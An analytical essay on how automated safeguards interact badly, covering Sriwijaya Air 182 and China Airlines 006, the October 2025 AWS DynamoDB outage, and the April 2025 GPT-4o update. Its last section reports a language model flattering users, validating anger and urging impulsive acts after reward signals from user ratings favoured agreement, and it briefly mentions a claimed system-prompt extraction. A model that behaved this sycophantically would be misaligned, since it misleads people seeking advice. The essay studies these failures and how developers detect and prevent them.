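The autothrottle computer had a monitor for this situation, the cruise thrust split monitor. It disconnects the autothrottle if the calculated thrust of the two engines differs while the autopilot is using at least 2.5 degrees of spoiler on one side to control roll. Spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise to reduce its lift, and they help the ailerons roll the aircraft when the control wheel turns far enough. The monitor works only with the flaps nearly or fully retracted, and not in the modes for take-off or an abandoned landing.

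Spoiler angle is a sensible thing to measure because it shows how much roll control the autopilot is applying. Engines can differ somewhat in thrust without causing trouble, and a gust or the start of a turn can raise the spoilers briefly, but uneven thrust and raised spoilers together suggest that the autopilot is compensating for the engines. Bank angle alone would have indicated a normal turn, which is what the pilots saw. Disconnecting the autothrottle also makes sense, because it stops the thrust gap from growing while the autopilot continues to control the bank.

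The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had concluded twenty years earlier that pilots could not be the only safeguard. Boeing had told airlines in 1994 how to deal with thrust levers that drift apart, and the FAA agreed that the procedure was adequate if crews followed it. But in eight reported incidents pilots had intervened late. The aircraft had banked more than 30 degrees in six of them, and more than 40 degrees in two. Because crews could overlook a problem that developed slowly, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 737-300, -400, and -500 Series Airplanes* (2000) required an improved autothrottle computer for all three models.

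KNKT found that flight 182 met the conditions for the monitor at 07:39:40, when the spoiler angle should have been 3.7 degrees. The autothrottle disengaged 30 seconds later. Lemme believes that if it had disengaged on time, the autopilot would still have had some control authority in reserve. The aileron figures make that doubtful, but the aircraft was still banked to the right at 07:39:40, and the thrust gap would have stopped growing.

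KNKT found the likely reason for the late disconnection by elimination. The autothrottle had also disconnected late on an earlier flight, when the aircraft carried a different autothrottle computer. Investigators found no relevant fault in the computer they tested or in the monitor's code. Inputs such as engine speed, temperature and flap position had probably been correct. On both flights the autothrottle disengaged only when a pilot turned the wheel further than the autopilot could, and spoiler position was the only input this would have changed. The computer had therefore probably read a spoiler angle below 2.5 degrees while the autopilot was on, which would have required an error of little more than one degree.

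That conclusion is an inference, because the flight recorder did not store spoiler positions. Boeing calculated them from the position of the control wheel, assuming the controls were adjusted normally. KNKT could not determine why the reading would have been low. Lemme treats a badly adjusted sensor as the established cause, but KNKT also listed a faulty sensor, a badly adjusted actuator and a broken or damaged linkage as possible causes.

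The monitor's designers had planned for a missing spoiler signal. If the computer detects that the signal is invalid, it substitutes an angle above 2.5 degrees, so the monitor can still act. It makes no such substitution for a value that is low but plausible. If the value is low enough, the autopilot's limit on turning the wheel keeps the reading below the threshold, and the monitor can act only after a person has taken over.

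This can apparently happen even when no part is broken. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), the FAA responded to a report that normal tolerances in adjusting the controls of the 737-300 and -400 could keep the spoilers below the level the monitor requires. It ordered several changes, including the removal of a device that limits aileron force. The order does not cover the 737-500, so it does not settle what happened on flight 182, but it concerns the same combination of autopilot limit and monitor threshold.

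The investigation found that a single broken wire from the flap sensor could also disable the monitor by making the computer read retracted flaps as extended. The FAA (2021) wrote that this hidden failure was highly unlikely to have caused the accident, but that the computer update it had required in 2000 did not properly account for it. The FAA (2022) later wrote that a failed spoiler input could not be detected without maintenance work on the flight controls. Sriwijaya had never adjusted the spoiler sensors on this aircraft, because nothing had happened that required it.

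### Sixty-five log entries and seven unreported flights

The aircraft's maintenance log contained 65 reports of autothrottle problems from 2013 onwards. In 48% of cases the engineers cleaned electrical connectors. They then ran the computer's built-in test, and when it showed no faults they stopped looking. On 3 January 2021, six days before the accident, a pilot reported the autothrottle unserviceable. An engineer cleaned a connector, and the system passed the test. Another pilot reported the same problem the next day. On 5 January an engineer cleaned a switch, and the system passed again, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Boeing 737-524 (WL) PK-CLC, Saturday 9 January 2021*.

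The test checked the electronics, so it missed the fault in the mechanical linkage. The log was more useful, with 61 entries about differences between the engines, mostly during descent, when the autothrottle has to bring both levers back. In six reports the right lever was slow to reach idle, and in two it was hard to move. The airline had replaced the right engine, but the problem continued. Nobody had examined the controls between the cockpit levers and the torque switch. The airline was under little pressure to do so, since airlines may dispatch a 737 without a working autothrottle, as TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022) notes.

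Flight data also showed seven earlier occasions on which the thrust levers had split. In five, the right lever came free by itself and the pilots apparently never noticed. On 7 January 2021, two days before the accident, a crew noticed that the aircraft was using fuel unevenly and only then saw that the levers were split. They realigned the levers by hand and switched the autothrottle back on while the autopilot stayed engaged.

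The captain of flight 182 had also commanded another of the seven flights, on 15 March 2020. His copilot selected a right turn and noticed that the aircraft was not turning right. He disconnected the autopilot to fly the turn by hand, and the captain then realised that the left thrust lever was at idle. The bank had reached 41 degrees to the left, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news service. The pilots matched the levers and continued the flight. None of the seven crews entered the event in the maintenance log, so the engineers kept working from reports that did not mention split levers. The airline analysed data from only a small share of its flights and did not look for uneven thrust until after the accident.

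### How much the masking explains

KNKT placed much of the responsibility on the crew's monitoring. It suggested that the pilots checked less because they trusted the automatic systems (automation complacency), and that they assumed the plane was turning right because they expected it to (confirmation bias).

The timing supports part of this criticism. The left lever began to move at 07:38:40 and the wings came level at 07:39:48. For most of those 68 seconds the autopilot still kept the aircraft turning right, though the levers and engine instruments showed the growing difference in thrust. For the next 17 seconds the aircraft was turning the wrong way, and the pilots' main attitude displays showed it. Pilots who flew the scenario in a simulator in Jakarta had enough time to notice the deviation. The crew of flight 182 had other duties as they passed 10,000 feet, and cloud may have hidden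 the horizon, but KNKT did not think this excused the lapse.

Complacency is a weaker explanation for the first 68 seconds. In simulator sessions in Jakarta and Las Vegas, pilots overlooked the split levers until they scanned the engine instruments. Five earlier crews of the same aircraft had noticed nothing, and the FAA's eight incidents followed a similar pattern. Crews usually miss a slow movement of one lever when speed, climb and turn are on target. Pilots have to look at the levers and the wheel to see the compensation, and they don't normally need to watch either in a climb under autopilot.

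Indonesia had no national standard for upset prevention and recovery training, which teaches pilots to avoid and recover from extreme attitudes. KNKT thought the lack of one may have left Sriwijaya's programme inadequate. Such training would not have revealed the uneven thrust earlier, but it could have led the captain to check his attitude display before he turned the wheel. A pilot who knew the aircraft's attitude would have had a better chance of surviving. AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* reports that Indonesia now requires the training for all airline pilots.

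### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco, when its outer right engine lost power. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes how the autopilot held the altitude and kept the wings nearly level, although the remaining engines could not maintain the speed. The autopilot could not move the rudder, which a pilot would normally use to counter uneven thrust, so it turned the control wheel further and further to the left. The captain, who was watching the speed fall, disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose by hand but did not apply the rudder. The aircraft rolled over to the right and dived into cloud.

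The crew regained control at about 9,500 feet. Everyone survived, though two people were seriously injured. The aircraft experienced loads of up to 5.1 times the force of gravity, according to This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985*. The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. In its view, the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. Unlike the pilots of flight 182, this crew knew that an engine was in trouble, but they did not know how much the autopilot was compensating for it until they disconnected the autopilot and faced the full effect at once. Code7700's *Case Study China Airlines 006* suggests that jet lag played a larger part than the NTSB concluded.

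### Rules for disengagement

Section 25.1329 of the US airworthiness rules, which the FAA rewrote in 2006, limits how much an aircraft may suddenly move when an automatic control disengages. In normal conditions, the movement must be minor and well within the pilots' ability to handle. In rare or abnormal conditions, it may be significant and may injure people, but recovery must not demand exceptional skill, alertness or strength. Each pilot must also get a visible and audible warning when the autopilot disengages, and a caution when the autothrottle does.

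A warning at disengagement alerts the pilot that the autopilot is off, but does not indicate that it was holding the wheel 19 degrees to the right. The FAA's guidance on the rule therefore also covers the period before disengagement. It describes autopilots that worked at the limit of their authority for a long time without the crew knowing, and recommends an alert when taking over could require exceptional skill. Its examples include a sustained roll command and an aircraft so far out of trim that it would pitch or roll as soon as the autopilot disengaged. A safety enhancement on autoflight design from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of US government and industry, also covers alerts for an autopilot near its limits and for an out-of-trim condition.

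The 2006 rule applies to new designs, so it did not cover the Sriwijaya aircraft, which Boeing delivered in 1994. An alert for sustained roll command could have sounded by 07:39:40, while the aircraft was still turning right, and given the crew about 25 seconds before the autopilot disengaged. The crew would still have had to work out the cause, because ice on a wing or an uneven fuel load can require the same correction.

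Designers also have to choose the alert's threshold and sensor carefully. If the threshold is too low, the alert will sound in ordinary turbulence and pilots will learn to ignore it, and if it is too high, the alert will come too late to help. Automatically disconnecting the autopilot at the limit would be worse than an alert, because pilots would have to take over when the stored correction is largest. On flight 182, an alert that used the spoiler reading would probably have failed along with the thrust split monitor, but the wheel position, which the flight recorder captured, clearly showed the correction.

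## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025: automatic repair that removed working capacity

Shortly before midnight on 19 October 2025, the addresses of DynamoDB, a large database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), disappeared from the internet's directory. AWS rents computers, storage and databases to other companies. Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted until 2:20 the next afternoon because other automatic systems responded badly to the missing addresses. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage affected most services in Northern Virginia, the most popular of the regions into which AWS divides its data centres.

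In this outage, systems built to keep the service running deleted working addresses and withdrew working machines. In the two air accidents, automatic controls had removed a natural tendency of the aircraft or hidden a fault from the pilots. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence of events, with times in Pacific daylight time.

### Address records and plans

To reach a service by name, a computer first looks up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. A DNS record links the name to one or more numerical addresses, and the computer connects to one of them. If the record is empty, the lookup returns no error and no address, so the computer cannot connect.

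DynamoDB's addresses lead to load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers. Each region has hundreds of load balancers, according to Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer who spoke about the outage at an AWS conference (machine-made transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). The records that hold the addresses have to change whenever AWS adds capacity, hardware fails or traffic shifts. Services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of records, so AWS automated the updates.

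A program called the planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan, a text file listing which of them should receive traffic and in what proportion. A second program, the enactor, carries out the plan by changing the records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. If the planner fails, the last plan stays in force. AWS runs three enactors, each in a different Availability Zone, a part of the region designed to fail separately from the others. All three do the same work independently, so updates continue if one stops.

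Under this design, a wrong plan should not stay in force for long, because an enactor soon applies a newer one. Howard said the designers had considered that an older plan might briefly replace a newer one, and had accepted this.

### How an old plan replaced a new one

Before applying a plan, an enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through DynamoDB's endpoints, the names under which customers reach the service. Each endpoint has a lock that lets only one enactor change it at a time. An enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again. Normally the enactors have to retry about equally often, but this time one had to retry several times in a row and fell far behind.

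Howard illustrated the race with made-up plan numbers, some of which appear in this simplified version.

| Step | Delayed enactor | Fast enactor | Plan in force at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than the last one applied | Working normally | An earlier plan |
| 2 | Waits for locks | Applies plan 145 | 145 |
| 3 | Gets the lock and applies plan 110 | Starts clean-up | 110 |
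| 4 | – | Deletes plan 110 because of its age | None |

The check in step 1 was correct at the time, but its result was out of date by step 3, and the enactor overwrote the newer plan without repeating the check.

The clean-up exists because every update creates a new set of records, and AWS was worried about running out of them. It deletes plans that are many generations older than the one just applied. Plans that old are normally no longer in use, but plan 110 had just become the active one. When the clean-up deleted it at 11:48 PM, every address for the main endpoint disappeared.

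Two other safeguards worked but did not stop the delayed enactor from writing the old plan. The lock prevents two enactors from writing to an endpoint at the same time, but the delayed enactor held the lock when it wrote. Route 53 also applies each batch of changes completely or not at all, which prevents partly written plans but does not check whether a plan is outdated.

Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, modelled the race condition from AWS's public description using a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of steps in a simplified system. With two enactors, the checker found an order in which the faster one applies plan 4, the slower one then applies plan 3, and the faster one deletes plan 3 during its clean-up.

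*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a translation of this model into another modelling language. The first version treated an enactor's whole job as one uninterruptible step, so the race could not occur. The race appeared once the job was split into three steps: receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Both models leave out the locks and the multiple endpoints. They show that the sequence AWS described is enough to delete an active plan, but they cannot confirm what the real code did.

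### Why redundancy made the race possible

A single enactor would finish one plan before starting the next, so it could not overwrite a new plan with an old one, and it would never have to wait for another enactor to release a lock. AWS added two more enactors in case one failed, which made both the delay and the overwriting possible. Each enactor could have passed a test by itself, like the two controllers that were each stable alone. The enactors interacted through the shared address record, where one enactor's change put into use a plan that another was about to delete.

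Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog that discussed Howard's talk, lists five mechanisms that contributed to the outage: the multiple enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing transactions and the ability to roll back a bad plan. All five were meant to improve reliability, and the blog considers them good design decisions.

Younas fixed his model by making the critical steps uninterruptible. The TLA+ article suggests that AWS had split the enactor's work for speed, but Howard said AWS cared little about the enactors' speed because only one of them had to make progress. By his account, AWS could have used a lock that covered all the endpoints, but chose not to because it would have made the system more complex.

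AWS had no formal model of this system before the outage. Engineers built one afterwards and found that the original design was correct, but that small code changes over the years had introduced the race. A model made at the design stage would therefore not have revealed it. Ordinary testing was also unlikely to find it. Howard said that a test might run a million times without producing the necessary timing.

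### Why the next plan did not repair the damage

The planner was still running, so the next plan should have restored the addresses soon, but a feature intended for emergencies prevented this. With every update, the enactors also set a rollback record pointing to the plan that had just been in force, so that an operator could quickly return to it. The update and the rollback record were in the same transaction, so either both changes succeeded or neither did. After the clean-up deleted the active plan, the rollback record had nothing to point to. The code could not handle this, so every new update failed on every enactor.

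AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems* explains that when every record appears unhealthy, Route 53 treats them all as healthy so that it does not return an empty answer. This is useful when health checks are wrong, but it cannot help when no records are left.

The outage was obvious immediately, but engineers needed 50 minutes to trace it to DynamoDB's DNS records. Hundreds of alarms were going off, and the team took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. The plans had long machine-generated identifiers, which tired people found hard to work with in the middle of the night. Many of the recovery tools also depended on a working enactor, so engineers first repaired some internal tools to speed up the rest of the recovery. They restored the records at 2:25 AM. Customers regained access over the next 15 minutes, as the empty answers stored in DNS caches expired.

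### The backlog in server management

The second stage began in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers, known as instances. A management system holds a temporary claim, called a lease, on each physical server and maintains it by checking the server every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. Instances already running continued to work, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

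When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew a very large number of leases. Many attempts timed out before it could complete them, and it put them back in the queue. This can stop all progress. Suppose, for illustration, that the system can process 1,000 leases a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. A queue of 5,000 clears in time. In a queue of 50,000, the first 5,000 attempts succeed, but the rest expire before their turn, go to the back of the queue and expire again. All Things Distributed's *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which a slow system leads its clients to retry and the retries make it slower.

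Engineers had no established recovery procedure for this situation. They tried several measures, and at 4:14 AM they began to limit incoming work and restart selected management machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease again.

This moved the backlog to the next system, which sends each new instance the network configuration it needs. That system had hours of delayed changes to process, and by 6:21 AM it was running slowly. New instances started, but for a while they had no working network connection.

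### Health checks that removed healthy capacity

AWS customers use Network Load Balancer to spread traffic over their own servers. It regularly checks its own machines, called nodes, and the servers behind them, and withdraws any that fail. During the backlog, it brought new instances into service before their network configuration had arrived, so some checks failed even though the node and the servers behind it were healthy. The results alternated between pass and fail, so AWS's systems repeatedly removed nodes and servers from DNS and returned them when the next check passed.

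This switching increased the load on the health-check system, which slowed down. The delayed checks then triggered automatic failover between Availability Zones. Failover takes a load balancer's capacity in one zone out of service and leaves the remaining zones to carry the traffic. That is the right response if the zone has failed, but here it removed capacity that could have handled requests. For example, if an application runs in three zones and each is 60% busy, losing one zone raises the load on the other two to 90%. Losing a second would require the last zone to carry 180% of its capacity, and customers would get errors.

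According to AWS's *Health checks for Network Load Balancer target groups*, Network Load Balancer sends traffic to all servers regardless of their health if they all fail their checks at the same time in every zone in use. But a partial failure can remove too much capacity without triggering this protection. Nolan (2022), in *Why Health Checks are Like Sidewalks*, describes an alternative. Envoy, a program that routes traffic between services, starts to ignore health checks once the share of healthy servers falls below a set percentage.

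Three years before the outage, Nolan warned that health checks work well against occasional individual failures but can make large disturbances worse. AWS's guidance for customers, *REL11-BP02 Fail over to healthy resources*, similarly lists overly sensitive failure detection and the lack of a dampening period (a wait before a resource returns to service) as common mistakes. A dampening period could have reduced the switching in October, but it would also have kept healthy machines out of service for longer after a false alarm.

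Automatic replacement caused a similar problem in Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. From 7:04 AM, automation terminated instances used by Lambda after health checks failed. EC2 launches were still impaired, so parts of Lambda were left with too few machines. Nolan calls this kind of automation a "killer health check". Replacing an instance helps only if the instance itself is faulty.

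Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, also replaces machines automatically. It does so when their credentials expire without renewal. Because it could not get new instances, some customers' databases stayed unavailable long after DynamoDB had recovered. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 AM on 21 October.

### What was interaction and what was an ordinary fault

AWS calls the race a latent defect, and the code had departed from a correct design. But the race was also an interaction, because it required more than one enactor. The failure to handle a missing plan, by contrast, was an ordinary software fault. A single enactor would have got stuck in the same way, and a test with one deleted plan could have exposed the fault. Howard thought that without this second fault the outage would still have been very large, but AWS would have recovered very quickly.

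The collapse in server management mainly involved one system and its own queue. DynamoDB's failure triggered the collapse, but any event that caused enough leases to expire together could have done the same.

The load-balancer failures resulted from an interaction between delayed network configuration, health checks and automatic failover. The health checks correctly found that some instances were unreachable, and failover withdrew capacity as designed. But the system was treating instances as broken when their configuration was only late. The clean-up had similarly assumed that an old plan was unused. Both assumptions were reasonable until another part of the system fell behind.

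AWS designed its customer support site to bypass an account data system if that system failed to respond successfully. During the outage, the system returned invalid responses instead, and the site locked out legitimate users. Similarly, the thrust monitor on Sriwijaya Air 182 had a substitute for a missing spoiler signal, but not for a wrong signal that looked plausible.

### Switching automation off and on again

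AWS's monitoring detected the health-check failures at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off automatic failover for the load balancers because it was removing working machines from service. All the available healthy machines could then return to service, and the connection errors stopped. AWS nevertheless lists the load-balancer disruption as lasting until 2:09 PM, when it switched failover back on.

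By then EC2 had been fully working for 19 minutes, and network configuration had been arriving at normal speed for about three and a half hours. Restoring failover while new instances were still waiting for their configuration could have started the same cycle again. But waiting meant that for four and a half hours AWS could not rely on automatic failover if a zone really failed.

AWS had prepared better for switching off its DNS automation. Howard said the team knew it could pause the system and leave all the records as they were. The state people would take over was simple, because the last plan stayed in force and older plans were on file. The team also knew that AWS might not be able to add capacity while the automation was off, but AWS plans its capacity weeks or months ahead. By 5:38 AM engineers had disabled the automation in every region, because the same race condition could have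 occurred in any of them.

Freezing the records protected the other regions, but in Northern Virginia it would only have preserved an empty record. Engineers needed a way to install a working plan there without an enactor, and many of their tools could not do that.

AWS's summary mentions no prepared procedure for the load balancers, and engineers took two hours and 44 minutes from detection to switch failover off. Nolan had recommended having a process ready for quickly disabling health checks. Switching off failover reversed its last action, because the healthy machines it had withdrawn could return to service. The pilots of Air France 447 did not have this advantage, because their autothrust left the engines at a temporary low setting when it disengaged.

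AWS customers can manually move traffic out of a zone. AWS's *Zonal shift for your Network Load Balancer* tells them to check the available capacity first and says they can shift only one zone at a time. After the outage, AWS said it would limit automatic failover too, by capping how much capacity a single load balancer can remove. It also promised to test the recovery of its server-management system and to limit incoming work in its network-configuration system based on queue length.

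Engineers had fixed the race condition and checked the fix by 22 October, and by 28 October the DNS automation was running again in all regions. AWS is also dividing DynamoDB into smaller units with separate DNS management, so that a single bad update cannot affect a whole region.

Howard also discussed, but did not commit to, sending AWS's routine changes through a slow path and keeping a fast one for emergencies. Most new plans came from routine shifts in capacity and traffic that could wait for hours, and with fewer plans the race would never have surfaced. But engineers would rarely use the fast path, so they might find out only in an emergency that it no longer worked.

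## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: added reward signals that weakened an existing check

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and some relied on it for deeply personal advice.

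Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise users when it should correct them. OpenAI's short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the update's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer statement on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), suggests that several changes, each apparently an improvement, together weakened a reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The software developer Simon Willison found the first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage (Willison, 2025).

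If OpenAI is right, the reward signals affected each other during training, before users received the model, whereas the automatic parts in the air accidents and the Amazon outage affected each other while the systems were running.

### How several reward signals train one model

Reward signals score a model's replies to prompts during reinforcement learning, the stage that follows training on text and on examples of good answers. The training program then makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI scores replies on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written description of intended behaviour, and whether users like them.

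Training usually needs a single score for each reply. The most common way to get one, according to *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), is a weighted sum, which multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, but it does not give the weights or the formula.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, work out the simplest case, a model that chooses between two replies. Let p be the probability of the flattering reply, and let F and C be the total scores of the flattering and the candid reply. One round of training changes p to p′, where

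ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + η·(F − C)

and η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Flattery becomes rarer in every round if F is less than C, and more common if F is greater. As with the eigenvalues in the example with two controllers, the sign decides whether a tendency dies away or grows.

A reward signal that scores flattery low therefore acts as a stabiliser during training. If the training text or another signal makes the model more flattering, later rounds will reverse the change as long as F stays below C. Once the model is in use, the signal no longer corrects it.

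### Two additions that pass alone and fail together

Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. A candid reply points out the flaws, and a flattering reply praises the plan. The primary reward signal scores the candid reply 1.0 and the flattering reply 0.6. Developers are considering two new signals, A and B, which both score the candid reply 0.2 and the flattering reply 0.9. Each would have a weight of 0.2, taken from the primary signal's weight so that the weights still add up to 1.

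With only A added, the candid reply scores 0.8·1.0 + 0.2·0.2 = 0.84 and the flattering reply scores 0.8·0.6 + 0.2·0.9 = 0.66. The result is the same with only B. With both, the primary signal's weight falls to 0.6, and the flattering reply scores higher. The table also applies the formula above with η = 1, starting from a model that flatters 10% of the time. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

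| Signals in use | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Flattery after 10 rounds | Flattery after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.2% | Almost none |
| Primary and A, or primary and B | 0.84 | 0.66 | 1.8% | Almost none |
| Primary, A and B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 14% | 86% |

Each addition reduces the candid reply's lead by 0.22, so the lead falls from 0.40 to 0.18 and then to −0.04. The effects on the lead are additive, but they interact in the model's behaviour because the sign of the lead determines which reply training reinforces. A and B would each pass a test that checks only which reply wins, but measuring the lead as well would show that each removes more than half of it.

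The candid reply loses once the new signals make up more than about 36% of the total weight. If developers instead kept the primary signal's weight at 1 and added A and B at 0.2 each, the candid reply would still win, by 1.08 to 0.96, but adding a third such signal would make it lose.

Real training usually also penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, which would stop the drift before flattery took over completely. The drift can still be slow enough for a short trial to miss. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with scores from a second language model, which followed written grading rules. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make the grader favour sycophantic replies. For each value, they compared rules that emphasised it with rules that emphasised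 its opposite. Rules emphasising the chosen values led to more inappropriate agreement than rules emphasising their opposites, by 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps and 2.95 points after 1,000.

### What OpenAI combined

OpenAI often tests many small changes to its training separately, combines them in one model and evaluates that model before release. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy.

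One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI considers such ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift. It believes the changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. It does not say what that signal measured, or whether it lost influence because its weight was reduced or because other signals outweighed it.

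Memory carries information about a user into later conversations, so it can also affect the model's behavior after training. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model in OpenAI's update. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference. The results support OpenAI's suspicion about memory, although real memories may be sparser and less accurate than these profiles.

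### Whether users reward flattery

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how developers can choose a user reaction to train on. The options it lists include thumbs ratings, a return to the chatbot the next day and the heart emoji, which it uses. It gives three reasons for this choice: hearts are common enough, easy to interpret and correlated with long-term satisfaction, but none of these properties shows that the reply was right.

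Some evidence suggests that users prefer to hear that they are right. A study in *Science* led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky tested 11 models on posts from an internet forum whose members judge whether the poster behaved badly. When the members had found the poster in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that in experiments with 2,405 people, a single sycophantic reply made participants less willing to apologise. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) reports that participants still trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

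Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker preference for agreeable replies in three public collections of human ratings. Raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often in cases where the user deserved agreement. When a user made an invalid moral claim, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on replies, but trailed by 2.3 points in a collection designed to study diverse values.

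Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer a possible reason for such differences. They conjecture that people who rate replies to their own questions reward agreement more, because they may believe the mistake in the question. Users who give thumbs ratings are rating replies to their own questions, so a company could reasonably expect them to reward flattery more than hired raters do. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, but they found that publicly available reward models, which score replies by learned human preferences, gave higher average scores to agreement than to correction on about 30% to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistake. When the researchers chose the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

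### Good test results and a wrong release

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with how users responded to the existing version. The small group seemed to like the new model. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance.

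The trial was also a poor check on the new reward signal. OpenAI says such trials use measures like thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had rewarded the model for replies likely to get a thumbs-up, and the trial also counted a thumbs-up as evidence of quality. If users gave flattering replies a thumbs-up, the flattery would have improved the trial's results. The stall warning on Air France 447 had a similar weakness, because it depended on the same speed readings whose failure had disabled the stall protection.

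OpenAI's expert testers, who judge a new model by talking to it, gave the only warning. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against favourable measurements. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But according to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder, a technology news site, the team responsible for the model's tone had found this version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. The report says that the version had won the user trials because people came back more often, and that managers, prioritising engagement, approved it against the team's advice.

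OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. It began rolling back to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid introducing new faults across its servers.

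### What the explanation leaves open

The return to the earlier model suggests that something in the update caused the behaviour, but it does not show which change did, or whether more than one was necessary. OpenAI hedged its explanation with "may", "likely" and "we believe", and published no ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time). To establish an interaction, it would have had to train versions with different combinations of the changes and measure sycophancy in each.

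The separate tests also do not show whether the sycophancy came from the combination of changes or from one change alone. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the release process did not measure sycophancy, so the signal from thumbs ratings could have made the model sycophantic on its own and still passed. In that case, OpenAI made the simpler mistake of giving one unsuitable signal too much weight, which would also fit its first statement about short-term feedback.

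The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback. In his version, the earlier prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. His claim remains unverified, and OpenAI did not mention such an instruction as a cause in its explanations.

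Experiments on smaller models show that the mechanism OpenAI describes is at least possible. Lu and Jiang trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward for accuracy alone, and it then answered 53.5% of problems correctly. When they added rewards for clarity and conciseness, it answered 35.9% correctly. The effect depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they found a similar decline in 19 of 30 training runs, and 18 of those used two closely related models. The experiments did not involve sycophancy, so they cannot show what happened to GPT-4o.

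### New release rules and later models

In May 2025 OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good and the evidence is limited to impressions or indirect measurements. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Under these rules, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update.

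OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o. The company says it measured over two-thirds fewer sycophantic replies from the successor, GPT-5, than from earlier versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. The same article reports that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less likely to encourage delusions or dependence.

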